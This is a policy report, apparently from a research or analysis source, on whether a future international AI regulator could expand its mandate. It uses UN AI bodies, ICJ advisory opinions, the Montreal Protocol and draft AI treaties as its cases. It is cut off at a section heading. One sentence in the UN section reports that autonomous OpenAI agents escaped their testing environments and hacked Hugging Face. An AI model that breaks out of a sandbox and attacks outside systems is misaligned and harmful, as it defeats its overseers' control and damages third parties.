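# Whether an international AI regulator could widen its mandate

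## What a mandate is, and which AI bodies exist in 2026

International organisations that deal with a single technology usually start with a narrow mandate. Twenty states founded what is now the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in 1865 to connect their telegraph lines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and to ensure that its own help was not used for military purposes. Some such organisations later took on work their founders had not given them, and a few of those went further than their members would accept. Others kept much the same mandate, even when the problems they dealt with changed.

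Governments are now discussing whether artificial intelligence needs such a body. If they create one, it will probably start small too, with the safety of civilian AI. But people also worry about dangers outside that field. A capable model might help someone make a pathogen, and armed forces are building AI into their own systems. This report therefore asks whether an AI regulator could later take on biosecurity (measures against the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous biological agents), or even the use of AI in nuclear command. Nuclear command means the people, procedures, computers and communications through which a state warns of attack and decides on, orders or prevents the use of nuclear weapons. No such regulator exists in December 2026, so the evidence has to come from older organisations and from what governments now say they would accept.

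### How states set up an international body

States can create an international body by treaty. Diplomats agree on a text, governments sign it, and each country ratifies it by its own procedure. The treaty takes effect once enough countries have ratified it, and it binds only those that join. The members of an existing organisation can also vote to set up a new body inside it. This is quicker, but they cannot give the new body more power than the parent organisation has.

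The UN General Assembly can only make recommendations to states, so a panel it creates cannot oblige any government or company to admit inspectors. The Security Council can make binding demands, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto them. An international AI inspectorate would therefore almost certainly need a treaty.

A body's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that states have given it. It determines what subjects the body covers, what the body may do about them, and who takes part. These three can vary separately, so a body can cover a very broad subject with almost no power over it, or have the right to enter only one kind of building. Powers range from studying a problem, through giving advice, setting standards and inspecting, to banning something outright. A "growing" mandate may mean a new subject, a new power or new members, and states that accept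 one may well refuse another.

Most of the organisations relevant here are technical bodies, which are international organisations that states set up for a specialised task requiring expert knowledge, such as inspecting nuclear material. Each has a permanent staff, called the secretariat, which works all year, while the member states typically meet for a few days or weeks. The secretariat drafts the agenda and the budget, hires the specialists, decides which site to visit first, and interprets vague wording in the founding text when a question arises. Two organisations with identical written mandates could therefore do rather different things.

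### The AI authority

To judge whether a regulator could widen its mandate, we need to specify the powers it starts with. This report therefore uses a hypothetical organisation, the AI authority, which is created by treaty and has these powers on its first day.

- Its staff may inspect large data centres in member states.
- They may test the most capable civilian AI models that developers in those states build.
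- It sets safety standards for such models.

The first two powers are forms of verification, which means using inspections, data or measurements to check that states keep an agreement. The authority starts with no task in biosecurity. It also has no access to anything military, because its treaty contains a military exclusion, which keeps military uses of AI outside its mandate. This exclusion is an assumption about what states would sign, and it seems fairly safe given how they wrote the UN's first mandate for civilian AI.

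In late 2026, the least realistic assumption about the AI authority is that both the United States and China would join it. According to estimates in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies in the two countries also develop almost all leading general-purpose models. An authority that neither country joined could inspect at most the remaining 10% of that computing power, so the AI authority is of interest only if both are members.

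### The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

The existing AI bodies are much weaker. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest. They synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and may also write thematic briefs. The resolution does not entitle them to test models or demand data from companies.

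The Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups, held for up to two days a year. Participants hear the Panel's report and discuss cooperation, and the two co-chairs write a summary. The first full session took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. The co-chairs of the second session also have to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, which is the closest the resolution comes to providing for negotiation.

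The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel says that the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". It also says that the Dialogue "is not a regulatory or enforcement body", so neither can inspect a data centre or ban a model.

The text of even this small mandate does not settle how the work is done day to day. The Assembly's resolution asked the Secretary-General only for "appropriate Secretariat support" within existing resources. The United Nations now says that the Secretary-General's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Gill, coordinates a secretariat that includes people from the ITU and from UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture. They handle logistics and administration and give "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", which could cover anything from booking rooms to drafting. The UN also says that the secretariat does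 not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. Those rules are sensible, but they came from officials, as the Assembly had referred to independence only in general terms.

The Panel has already used its freedom to issue briefs. In September 2026 it described how autonomous AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an account of that month's UN meetings by the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, covers the episode. The Assembly's wording allows a brief on a recent incident involving a named company, even though this is quite different from an annual digest of research.

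The Assembly left much less room on military matters, and the limit became stricter as the drafts progressed. In the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states first promised to create the Panel. In the next revision, from June 2025, the phrase applied to the new resolution, which "focuses on" non-military AI. The revision of 17 July applied it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" and replaced "focuses on" with "are limited to". The Assembly adopted that version, so the Panel's forty scientists may study only non-military AI.

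The restriction appears only in the preamble, in a clause that opens with "bearing in mind". None of the twelve numbered paragraphs that follow mentions military AI. Lawyers generally treat a preamble as a guide to interpretation and look to the numbered paragraphs for the decisions. A panel that wanted a wider mandate could have argued that its task, "opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence", had no military exception, and that the preamble only indicated where to put the emphasis.

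By contrast, the Panel read its mandate narrowly. It wrote in section 4.2 of its July 2026 report that the resolution "explicitly limits" its activities, and it left out military applications and lethal autonomous weapons. It also concluded that risks from the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies fall outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain", although the Assembly had mentioned neither chemistry nor biology.

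The exclusion is only partial. Section 4.1 of the United Nations report lists questions on which the evidence is too thin for confident conclusions, including the danger that terrorists or other private groups will use chemistry and biology to cause harm. The Panel wrote there that AI is reducing the expertise people need to make and use bioengineered agents, but that scientists still have a poor grasp of how large the risk is. So the Panel may study how a model helps a terrorist group but not how it helps an army's weapons programme. The scientific question, how far the model helps a person make something dangerous, is much the same in both cases. A laboratory doing defence research, or an armed group that a government supplies, does not fall clearly on either side.

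The Panel may have read its mandate cautiously because its future could depend on a coming vote. The Assembly may decide whether the Panel's terms of reference continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, in 2027, and the Panel has little to gain from a dispute about weapons before then. This is a guess about motive, and the Panel's members may simply have thought the wording clear. They did not claim the right to decide for themselves to take on new kinds of work, and the report ends with the Panel "ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

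The UN General Assembly's resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, in turn expressly excludes civilian AI. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that governments held their first UN gathering on military AI, an informal exchange, only in June 2026.

### A new organisation in Shanghai, and proposals for others

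China has sponsored the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has its own founding treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, and states signed the treaty in Shanghai a year later. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, has called it the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI and an open platform that more countries are welcome to join. His remarks appear in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua republished on the Chinese news site 东南网.

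As its name suggests, the organisation exists for cooperation. Like the Panel and the Dialogue, it cannot inspect a data centre or forbid a model. Unlike them, it has a treaty that belongs to its members, who could in principle agree to amend it without going through the General Assembly. It is less clear whether an organisation that China launched could attract the United States.

Other governments want stronger oversight but have not yet set it up. On 21 September 2026, a coalition that included Germany and Canada called for a global oversight body for AI, while the United States and other major players stayed out (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). Finland and Norway led the declaration. More than 20 countries and the European Union signed it, asking for governments to place frontier models, the most advanced ones, under binding international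 oversight instead of letting companies regulate themselves (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Such a declaration does not oblige anyone to admit inspectors, but it does show that a fair number of middle-sized states would like someone to have the power to inspect.

Singapore, one of the signatories, has been more specific about the design. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves the detailed duties for later. The usual model is the UN's 1992 climate convention, which led to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Choosing this kind of treaty would matter for how a mandate grows, because the founders would be planning for additions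 from the start.

Balakrishnan also said that AI may need an institution to do some of what the ITU and the IAEA do. The ITU mainly sets standards and allocates radio frequencies, while the IAEA also sends inspectors into nuclear plants. In Garekar's report of the speech, the function Balakrishnan named was setting common technical standards. He also wanted rigorous testing before developers deploy their systems, but did not assign it to an international staff. He thought it "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

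UN Secretary-General António Guterres also called in September for work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In November he asked for a framework within a year. He cannot create one himself, and the General Assembly may not help. It adopted the Panel's mandate by consensus, but a vote on AI in its Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, went 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, so the larger side had well under half of the states that took part.

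### What Washington and Beijing say

The two governments that matter most set out their positions on 23 September 2026, at a ministerial meeting on AI and international security that France held as president of the Security Council. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the possible loss of human control over them.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports the invited speakers' requests, which cover some of what the AI authority would do. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow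 agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with systems of evaluation and verification. Of these requests, evaluation and verification are the closest to the work of an inspectorate.

The United States opposed global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to his statement as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. He also argued that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Xinhua report on the Security Council meeting. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, Global Times reported.

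The word "drift" suggests that Kratsios was objecting to what talks might turn into. He was already worried that a mandate would widen, though no one had yet granted one. A promise that the AI authority would begin with three modest powers would not address that worry, and might even confirm it. The United States does accept some arrangements, however. The Center on International Cooperation counts a narrow deal with China on AI incidents among the developments of the same weeks. The United States seems to object to a standing organisation with authority over American companies, while leaving room for specific bargains between governments.

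China took the opposite position. Fu Cong told the Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and that states should soon form a global governance framework with broad consensus, coordinating their development strategies, rules and technical standards. He also criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology and pressure on countries to choose sides. This plainly referred to American policy, although he did not name the United States in the version 东南网 published. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, reports that he also warned against "digital hegemony", but it is the only source for that phrase.

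The other permanent members took positions between these two. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary spoke of safety, transparency from companies and preparing for accidents. According to 尚 and 谭's summary of the speech, Russia's deputy ambassador wanted humans to keep control of AI, but with each state setting its own controls and any international dialogue resting on consensus among governments. An organisation on Russian terms could host discussions but could hardly send inspectors.

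China's support for global governance also appears limited. Fu asked for a framework, more say for developing countries and openness in software, and he insisted that each country has the right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services. In the statement as 东南网 printed it, he did not offer to let foreign staff into Chinese data centres or to submit Chinese models to outside tests. A framework that waits for broad consensus also makes it easy for reluctant states to delay. China has endorsed a global framework, which the United States has refused, but neither country has agreed to inspection.

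## Lawful widening and mandate creep

The White House science adviser warned that talks on AI might "drift toward global governance", but drift is only one way an international body can gain new powers. Member states often widen a mandate on purpose, and many treaties set out in advance how they may do so. A government deciding whether to join needs to know which of these routes are open, because some would let the body gain power over that government without asking it again.

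### Five routes to a wider mandate

Mandates grow by five main routes, which differ in who has to agree and in whom the result binds.

| Route | Who must agree | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the treaty | Member states, each by ratifying | Usually only the states that ratify, but under some charters every member once enough have ratified |
| Adding an optional protocol | Each state that wants to take part | Only the states that join |
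| Using an adjustment power already in the treaty | Whichever majority, council or official the treaty names | Every member |
| Agreeing to reinterpret the treaty | All members, at least tacitly | Every member |
| Unapproved practice by the secretariat | Nobody outside the secretariat | Formally nobody |

Amendment is the most formal route. Unless a treaty has a special rule, a state that does not ratify an amendment stays under the old text, so two versions can apply at once. It is hard to run an organisation under two versions of its constitution, and the founders of large organisations often chose a different rule. For example, an amendment to the UN Charter binds every member once two-thirds have ratified it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. So a state can be bound by a change it opposed, even when the change is made by formal amendment.

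An optional protocol is a separate treaty that states attach to an existing one. A majority cannot impose it on other states, so its coverage may be patchy. Nuclear inspectors gained wider access this way through the Additional Protocol of 1997, which some countries with nuclear plants have still not accepted.

When states join a treaty with an adjustment power, they agree that someone may later change specified parts of the rules. They consent only once, before they know what the changes will be. How much control they give up depends on which parts the treaty allows to be changed.

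Members can also agree to read the text differently without amending it. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for most Security Council decisions, which seems to mean that all five must vote in favour. But from early on, the Council allowed decisions to pass when a permanent member abstained, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, accepted this as the members' general practice. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice counts in interpreting a treaty if it "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". Strictly, all the parties must agree, although some may do so by staying silent.

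Finally, the staff may simply start doing something new, as the secretariat of the World Health Organization (WHO) did in 2003 when it advised against travel to cities with the lung disease SARS.

Mandate creep means widening a mandate through practice or interpretation without a clear decision by the member states. Amendments, protocols and adjustments are not creep, however far they go, because states decided on them or on the procedure that produced them. Staff practice that widens the mandate without the members' approval is creep. A reinterpretation is not creep if the members adopt it in a joint declaration, but it is harder to tell when a new reading simply becomes habitual.

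### Practices that states tolerate

The hard case is a practice that states know about and tolerate for years but never vote on. The World Bank's founding articles, for example, forbid it to interfere in its members' politics and allow it to weigh only economic considerations. In 1990 its general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, advised that the Bank could still help governments reform their civil services and legal systems where these affected the economy. The Bank then lent a great deal of money for such "governance" work, and its members have never amended the articles to mention it.

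In *To Reform the World*, the legal scholar Guy Fiti Sinclair (2017) describes three expansions: the Bank's move into governance, the International Labour Organization's move from setting labour standards to giving governments technical assistance, and the UN's move into peacekeeping. "There's nothing in the charter about that", he said of the armed missions that the UN began in the 1950s, in an article about the book, Victoria University of Wellington's *Nation building and the making of modern states* (2017). He argues that all three organisations expanded without formally amending their treaties, and that their defenders justified the expansion as necessary for making modern states on a broadly Western model. In his account, international law was central to this expansion, and lawyers contributed to it. His cases show that a difficult amendment procedure does not guarantee a fixed mandate,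 but because he studied organisations that had grown, we cannot infer from them how often attempts to expand fail.

A government that stays silent about a practice may agree with it, may not have noticed it, or may dislike it but not enough to start a dispute. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that silence can amount to acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. This test works fairly well for the World Bank, whose directors represent the member governments and approve the loans, but less well for something like an inspectorate's internal manual, which few governments will read.

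A reasonable test is whether governments knew about the practice and had an easy chance to stop it, for instance when they approved the budget. By that test, the Bank's governance lending began as creep and gradually became something closer to agreed reinterpretation. Such cases are hard to contest because nobody can date the change. States that object in the first year may be told that the work is only a pilot, and by the tenth year they may be told that it is too late to object.

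### Implied powers

Lawyers who defend an organisation's growth usually rely on implied powers, which the founding treaty does not mention but which are necessary for the tasks it does. The idea is older than the UN. In 1926, in a dispute over night work in bakeries, the ICJ's predecessor held that the International Labour Organization, which was set up to protect employees, could also propose limits on employers' own work where this was incidental to protecting their staff.

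The leading case followed the murder of Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in Jerusalem in September 1948. After this and other attacks on UN personnel, the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the UN itself could claim compensation from a state responsible for harming its agents. The Charter had no express provision on this.

In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the ICJ decided that the UN could bring claims on behalf of people injured while working for it. The Court reasoned that the UN has to send people on dangerous missions, and that they cannot work well without protection. If they relied on their own governments for it, they might lose the independence that the Charter demands. The Court also thought that the UN could not function if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together every time it made a claim. The general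 rule was that the UN has the powers that are "essential to the performance of its duties", even if the Charter does not mention them.

How strict the word "essential" is depends on what the power has to be essential for. Four of the fifteen judges rejected the claim on behalf of victims. One of them, Green Hackworth of the United States, argued that an implied power must derive from a power the treaty expressly grants. The majority was willing to start from the organisation's purposes and functions, which are much broader.

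In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the Court went further. The Soviet Union had refused to pay for the UN forces sent to Egypt after the Suez crisis and to the Congo, and France had refused to pay for the Congo force. The Soviet government argued that only the Security Council could create such forces, but the General Assembly had set up the one in Egypt. By nine votes to five, the judges found that the costs of both were ordinary UN expenses, which the Assembly could divide among the members. They noted that the Council's responsibility for peace under the Charter is "primary", not exclusive, and that Egypt had consented to the force on its territory. More generally, they presumed that the UN was within its powers when it took action appropriate for fulfilling one of its stated purposes.

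An action can be appropriate without being essential, so this test was much easier to pass. The UN's purposes include keeping the peace and cooperating on economic, social and humanitarian problems, so almost any action could qualify. But the opinion was only advisory, and both governments still refused to pay.

### The WHO's question about nuclear weapons

In May 1993 the WHO's member states voted to ask the ICJ whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO Constitution, given the effects on health and the environment. Two campaign groups had pressed for a ruling. The physicians' organisation IPPNW concentrated on health, while the lawyers' organisation IALANA sought a broader request from the UN General Assembly, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 Years Later* (2026).

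The WHO resolution, which the Court reproduced in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), makes roughly the following argument.

1. No health service in the world could do much to relieve the effects of even one nuclear weapon.
2. Prevention is therefore the only appropriate way to deal with those effects.
3. Prevention requires clarity about whether international law permits the use of nuclear weapons, and states had disagreed about this for 48 years.
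4. The WHO directs and coordinates international health work, may propose treaties on health, and may take all necessary action to attain its objective, which is the highest possible level of health for all peoples.
5. So the WHO may ask the Court whether using nuclear weapons is lawful.

On 8 July 1996 the Court voted eleven to three not to answer, the first time it had turned down a request for an advisory opinion. A specialised agency such as the WHO may ask only legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities. The judges accepted that this was a legal question and held that the political motives behind it were irrelevant, but they found that it fell outside the scope of the WHO's activities.

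The judges objected mainly to the third premise. They agreed that the WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare for them. But the injuries would be the same whether or not the attack was lawful, so a ruling on legality would not determine what the WHO should do about them. The WHO could also carry out only the kinds of prevention that its Constitution assigned to it. The judges noted that in a 1987 report, the WHO's own experts had called preventing nuclear war the only approach, but had added that it was not for the experts to outline the political steps.

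The Court then turned to the principle of speciality, under which an international organisation, unlike a state, has no general powers and may act only within the purposes its members gave it. The Court held that the WHO had no implied power to address the legality of weapons, because such a power was not a "necessary implication" of its purposes. The judges returned to the language of the Court's 1949 opinion and did not apply the generous presumption of its 1962 opinion.

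They also relied on the division of labour within the UN system, where the UN deals with the use of force and disarmament and each specialised agency keeps to its own sector. Otherwise, an agency could claim a say over whether states could lawfully use a weapon just by showing that the weapon affected its objectives. The UN's food agency could point to damage to crops, and UNESCO could point to damage to monuments.

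The WHO's supporters also argued that its past practice and the majority vote for the request entitled it to ask the question. The Court replied that the earlier WHO resolutions and reports had dealt with health effects, never with legality, and that one contested resolution could not by itself establish a practice on which the members agreed. A majority vote could not authorise an organisation to exceed its treaty, even if it followed every rule of procedure. The General Assembly had "welcomed" the WHO's request, but the judges took this as political support, not a grant of competence.

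Mandate creep is therefore different from illegality. The WHO's request was outside its mandate, but it was not creep, because the members voted for it openly. Creep can also turn out to be lawful, as when a secretariat takes on a task that no state has voted for and a court later finds that it had an implied power to do so.

The three dissenting judges did not all give the same reply. Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana thought the majority had misread the question. He took the WHO to be asking about its members' obligations under its own Constitution, which an organisation should surely be able to do. Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka objected to applying speciality so rigidly, arguing that the work of UN bodies overlaps and that a health organisation facing injuries it cannot treat has to concern itself with prevention. Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone also held that the question was about effects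 on health and the environment, and that these were plainly the WHO's business.

Weeramantry's argument is persuasive against a narrow view of medicine, but it has no obvious limit, since war, poverty and bad roads all cause injuries that are better prevented than treated. Shahabuddeen's argument is harder to dismiss. The majority answered that the WHO could not seek an interpretation of its Constitution on matters outside its functions, which comes close to assuming the point in dispute.

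On the same day that it refused the WHO's request, the Court found that it had jurisdiction to answer the General Assembly, which has a general mandate, unlike the WHO, according to the summary in *Legality of the threat of use of nuclear weapons* (1996). The Assembly had voted in December 1994, by 78 to 43 with 38 abstentions, to ask whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance.

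The AI authority's position would be more like the WHO's. If states created it outside the UN system, the argument from the UN's division of labour might not apply, but the principle of speciality would. Its lawyers would have to show that the authority needed a new power to carry out its existing tasks, not just that AI makes some other danger worse.

### Planned growth in the Montreal Protocol

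The principle of speciality restricts an organisation but not the states that created it, which can still give it a new purpose. The Montreal Protocol shows how states can plan for this. They signed it in 1987 to reduce the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Its annexes list the chemicals it controls, and it has one procedure for tightening the limits on a listed chemical and another for adding a new one.

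The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by adjustment. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Under the clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decision is "binding on all Parties" and normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice. A country that voted against it has to comply or leave the treaty. But to add a chemical, the parties have to amend the Protocol, and the amendment binds only those that ratify it.

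The parties to the Montreal Protocol used both procedures at a single meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992. The adjustments brought forward the end of CFC production in developed countries to 1996 and bound every party from September 1993, as the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* sets out. The amendment added further chemicals, including the pesticide methyl bromide. It took effect only in June 1994, and only for the countries that had ratified it.

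Adjustments made the Protocol much stricter without extending it to any new chemicals. In 1987 states had agreed only to halve their CFC production by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and two years later they brought that date forward. The UN Environment Programme's list, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, includes further rounds in 1995 and 1997.

The Protocol's biggest change of subject came in Kigali on 15 October 2016, when its parties agreed to control hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Many manufacturers had turned to HFCs as they gave up CFCs and their first substitutes. HFCs do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so the Protocol had helped to create a climate problem. It was not obvious that an ozone treaty should deal with that problem, since the parent treaty of 1985, reprinted in *The Vienna Convention* (2025), was meant to protect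 against harm from changes to the ozone layer. India and some other countries objected for years that HFCs belonged under the climate treaties.

The parties settled the matter by amending the protocol. *Amendement au Protocole de Montreal* (2016) adds Article 2J, which requires countries to cut their use of HFCs in stages, eventually by 80 to 85 per cent. It also leaves HFCs under the climate treaties. The amendment took effect in 2019 for the countries that had ratified it by then. The United States had pushed for the amendment but had no duty under it to cut HFCs until ratifying it in 2022.

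Countries that stay out face some pressure, because the amendment provides for a ban on trade in HFCs with them from 2033. Still, no country had a new subject imposed on it by a vote. The process was also slow. Small island states and others first proposed controls on HFCs in 2009, and the amendment was adopted seven years after that and came into force almost ten years after it.

The Protocol had advantages that an AI treaty might lack. Relatively few companies made the chemicals, and those companies had substitutes to sell. But its division between limits and subjects is still a useful benchmark for the AI agreements that researchers have drafted.

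### Who could change the scope of an AI agreement

Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, wrote the most detailed draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles. It would ban training any AI model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, and a technical body under a Director-General would run it.

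Thresholds would be easy to change. The technical body could propose new ones, and either Council member could veto them. If delay posed a security risk, the Director-General could impose a change at once, and it would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The same emergency power would cover the size of the chip clusters subject to monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research, so one official could make a line of research illegal worldwide for a month.

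Article VIII also lets a division of the technical body "modify the definition of restricted research" as conditions change, following the procedure in Article III. Scher and colleagues want this flexibility because researchers might find a route to superintelligence that needs few chips, such as AI modelled on the brain. But Article VIII is missing from Article III's list of articles for which the technical body may propose changes, although the emergency power mentions it. A government that disliked a permanent redefinition could therefore argue that the body had no power to make it.

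The draft's definition of AI is broad as well, covering any computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. The drafters concede that it may be too broad and needs refining to exclude tools like spellcheckers. An agency with such a definition could move into new areas without changing it.

Changing the articles' basic purposes or the governance structure requires an amendment under Article XIV. The Council must circulate its proposal to all parties with an explanation, but the amendment takes effect "upon consensus of the Executive Council". The clause does not mention ratification, so the amendment would apparently bind all parties. Brazil or Japan could recommend changes, which the Council would have to consider but would not have to adopt.

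Under the draft, two governments could change the subject matter for all the others. This is almost the reverse of the Montreal Protocol, where such a change needs each country's consent. The change would be lawful, since the others would have accepted the procedure when they joined, and it would not be creep. But it could easily become overreach, which is when a body widens its mandate in a way that states whose cooperation it needs refuse to accept.

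An unhappy member could leave, but Article XV requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or render them permanently inoperable. After that, the remaining parties could still sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. The United States and China, however, could each veto any widening they disliked.

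An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would give the agency more discretion. The agency would adjust both of the treaty's computing thresholds, and the clause assigning this task does not require a vote of the member states. The agency would also research very powerful AI, and could lift the moratorium if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The same staff would thus enforce the ban, study how to build the banned systems, and judge whether they were ready to build them. States would still have to negotiate the agreement founding the agency, and might well insist on a council to supervise it.

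*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) took a more cautious approach. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for meeting minimum safety standards. Countries could then ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified places. The paper does not draft a treaty, and much of the organisation's scope would depend on later negotiation. States would agree on which types of risk to cover and on a process for writing standards, and the standards would follow separately. The proposal calls for a board with members from states with frontier AI, states without it, and technical and civil society groups. One aim is to keep anyone from using the organisation for political ends outside its mandate.

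The mandate would cover civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define in two slightly different ways. One definition includes everything except AI "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. The other depends on how people use the technology. If a company builds a general-purpose model for the public and an army later adopts it, the model is civilian under the first definition and the organisation could set standards for it, but its military use is outside the mandate under the second. If the treaty included both definitions, the staff or the members could greatly widen the mandate just by preferring the first.

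The proposal also treats civilian governance as a possible "testing ground" for methods that might one day apply to armed forces. That may be sensible, but a government worried about mandate creep would read it as a plan to widen the mandate later.

### Rigid and flexible treaties

A rigid treaty is easier to sign, because governments know what they are accepting, but advances in AI could quickly make it obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a developer who stayed within a fixed limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could, three years after signing, train a model that would have taken 27 times as much computation on the day of signing. Over seven years, the time states spent negotiating the Kigali Amendment, the factor would be about 2,000. The draft's ban on research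 is meant to slow this trend, but its drafters expect some progress to continue.

Making a treaty hard to amend also does not reliably keep a body within its original limits. When members cannot amend the treaty and the problem keeps changing, the staff and the more impatient governments have a reason to stretch its wording, as in Sinclair's histories. A government that fears mandate creep may therefore be safer with a workable procedure for changing the mandate than with none.

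But states must place a great deal of trust in a body that can redefine its own scope. Those that doubt it may refuse to join, or join and then obstruct its inspectors and its budget. The Montreal compromise avoids much of this by making it easy to change limits but hard to change which subjects are covered.

The ozone treaty's distinction between tightening limits and widening coverage would be harder to apply to AI. The treaty lists the chemicals it covers, so adjusting a limit cannot bring in a new one. A computing threshold, however, determines both how strict the rules are and whom they cover. According to Scher and colleagues, a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations takes about a week on 16 advanced chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If officials lowered the monitoring threshold tenfold from that level, it would cover a run of about seventeen hours on the same chips.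 The rules would then reach university laboratories and makers of small specialised models, some of them for biology or medicine. A formally technical adjustment would thus give the regulator a new subject and new people to inspect.

The founders of the AI authority could limit mandate creep by setting a range within which a council may move the threshold, and by listing the kinds of model that no adjustment can bring in. Any further widening would need an amendment and fresh consent from each member. For the United States, this would normally mean a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

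## Spillover from one task to the next

The rules in a treaty determine how states can widen a mandate. One long-standing explanation of why they would want to is spillover, in which a mandate widens because a body cannot do its first task well without taking on a second. If this explanation is right, a regulator with a narrow mandate will tend to outgrow it, whatever its founders intended.

### From Mitrany to Haas

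The idea grew out of functionalism, the view that states can build peace by solving practical problems together instead of writing a world constitution. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist in Britain, set out this view in *A Working Peace System* in 1943. He expected experts from different countries to cooperate on a growing list of shared problems. He thought the people who benefited would gradually, and more or less automatically, shift their loyalty to the organisations that served them.

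Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought that cooperation would spread from one task to the next only if someone pushed for it. In 1958 he published a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, in which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had put their coal and steel industries under a joint authority. His theory, which became known as neofunctionalism, gives officials, trade unions and firms a much larger role than Mitrany's does. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, single it out among the early theories of regional integration for its ambition and for how much criticism it has attracted.

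The argument has four premises.

1. Tasks that governments treat as separate in fact depend on one another.
2. A body that has only the first task will therefore do it badly unless it also takes on the second.
3. The body's officials, and the interest groups that deal with it, will notice this and press for the second task.
4. Governments would rather extend the mandate than let the first task fail.

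Abolishing tariffs on steel does little good if national railways charge more to carry foreign steel, so a body that oversees a common steel market will soon seek a say over freight rates. Its mandate widens as a result, and the process can begin again from the new task.

### Objections to each premise

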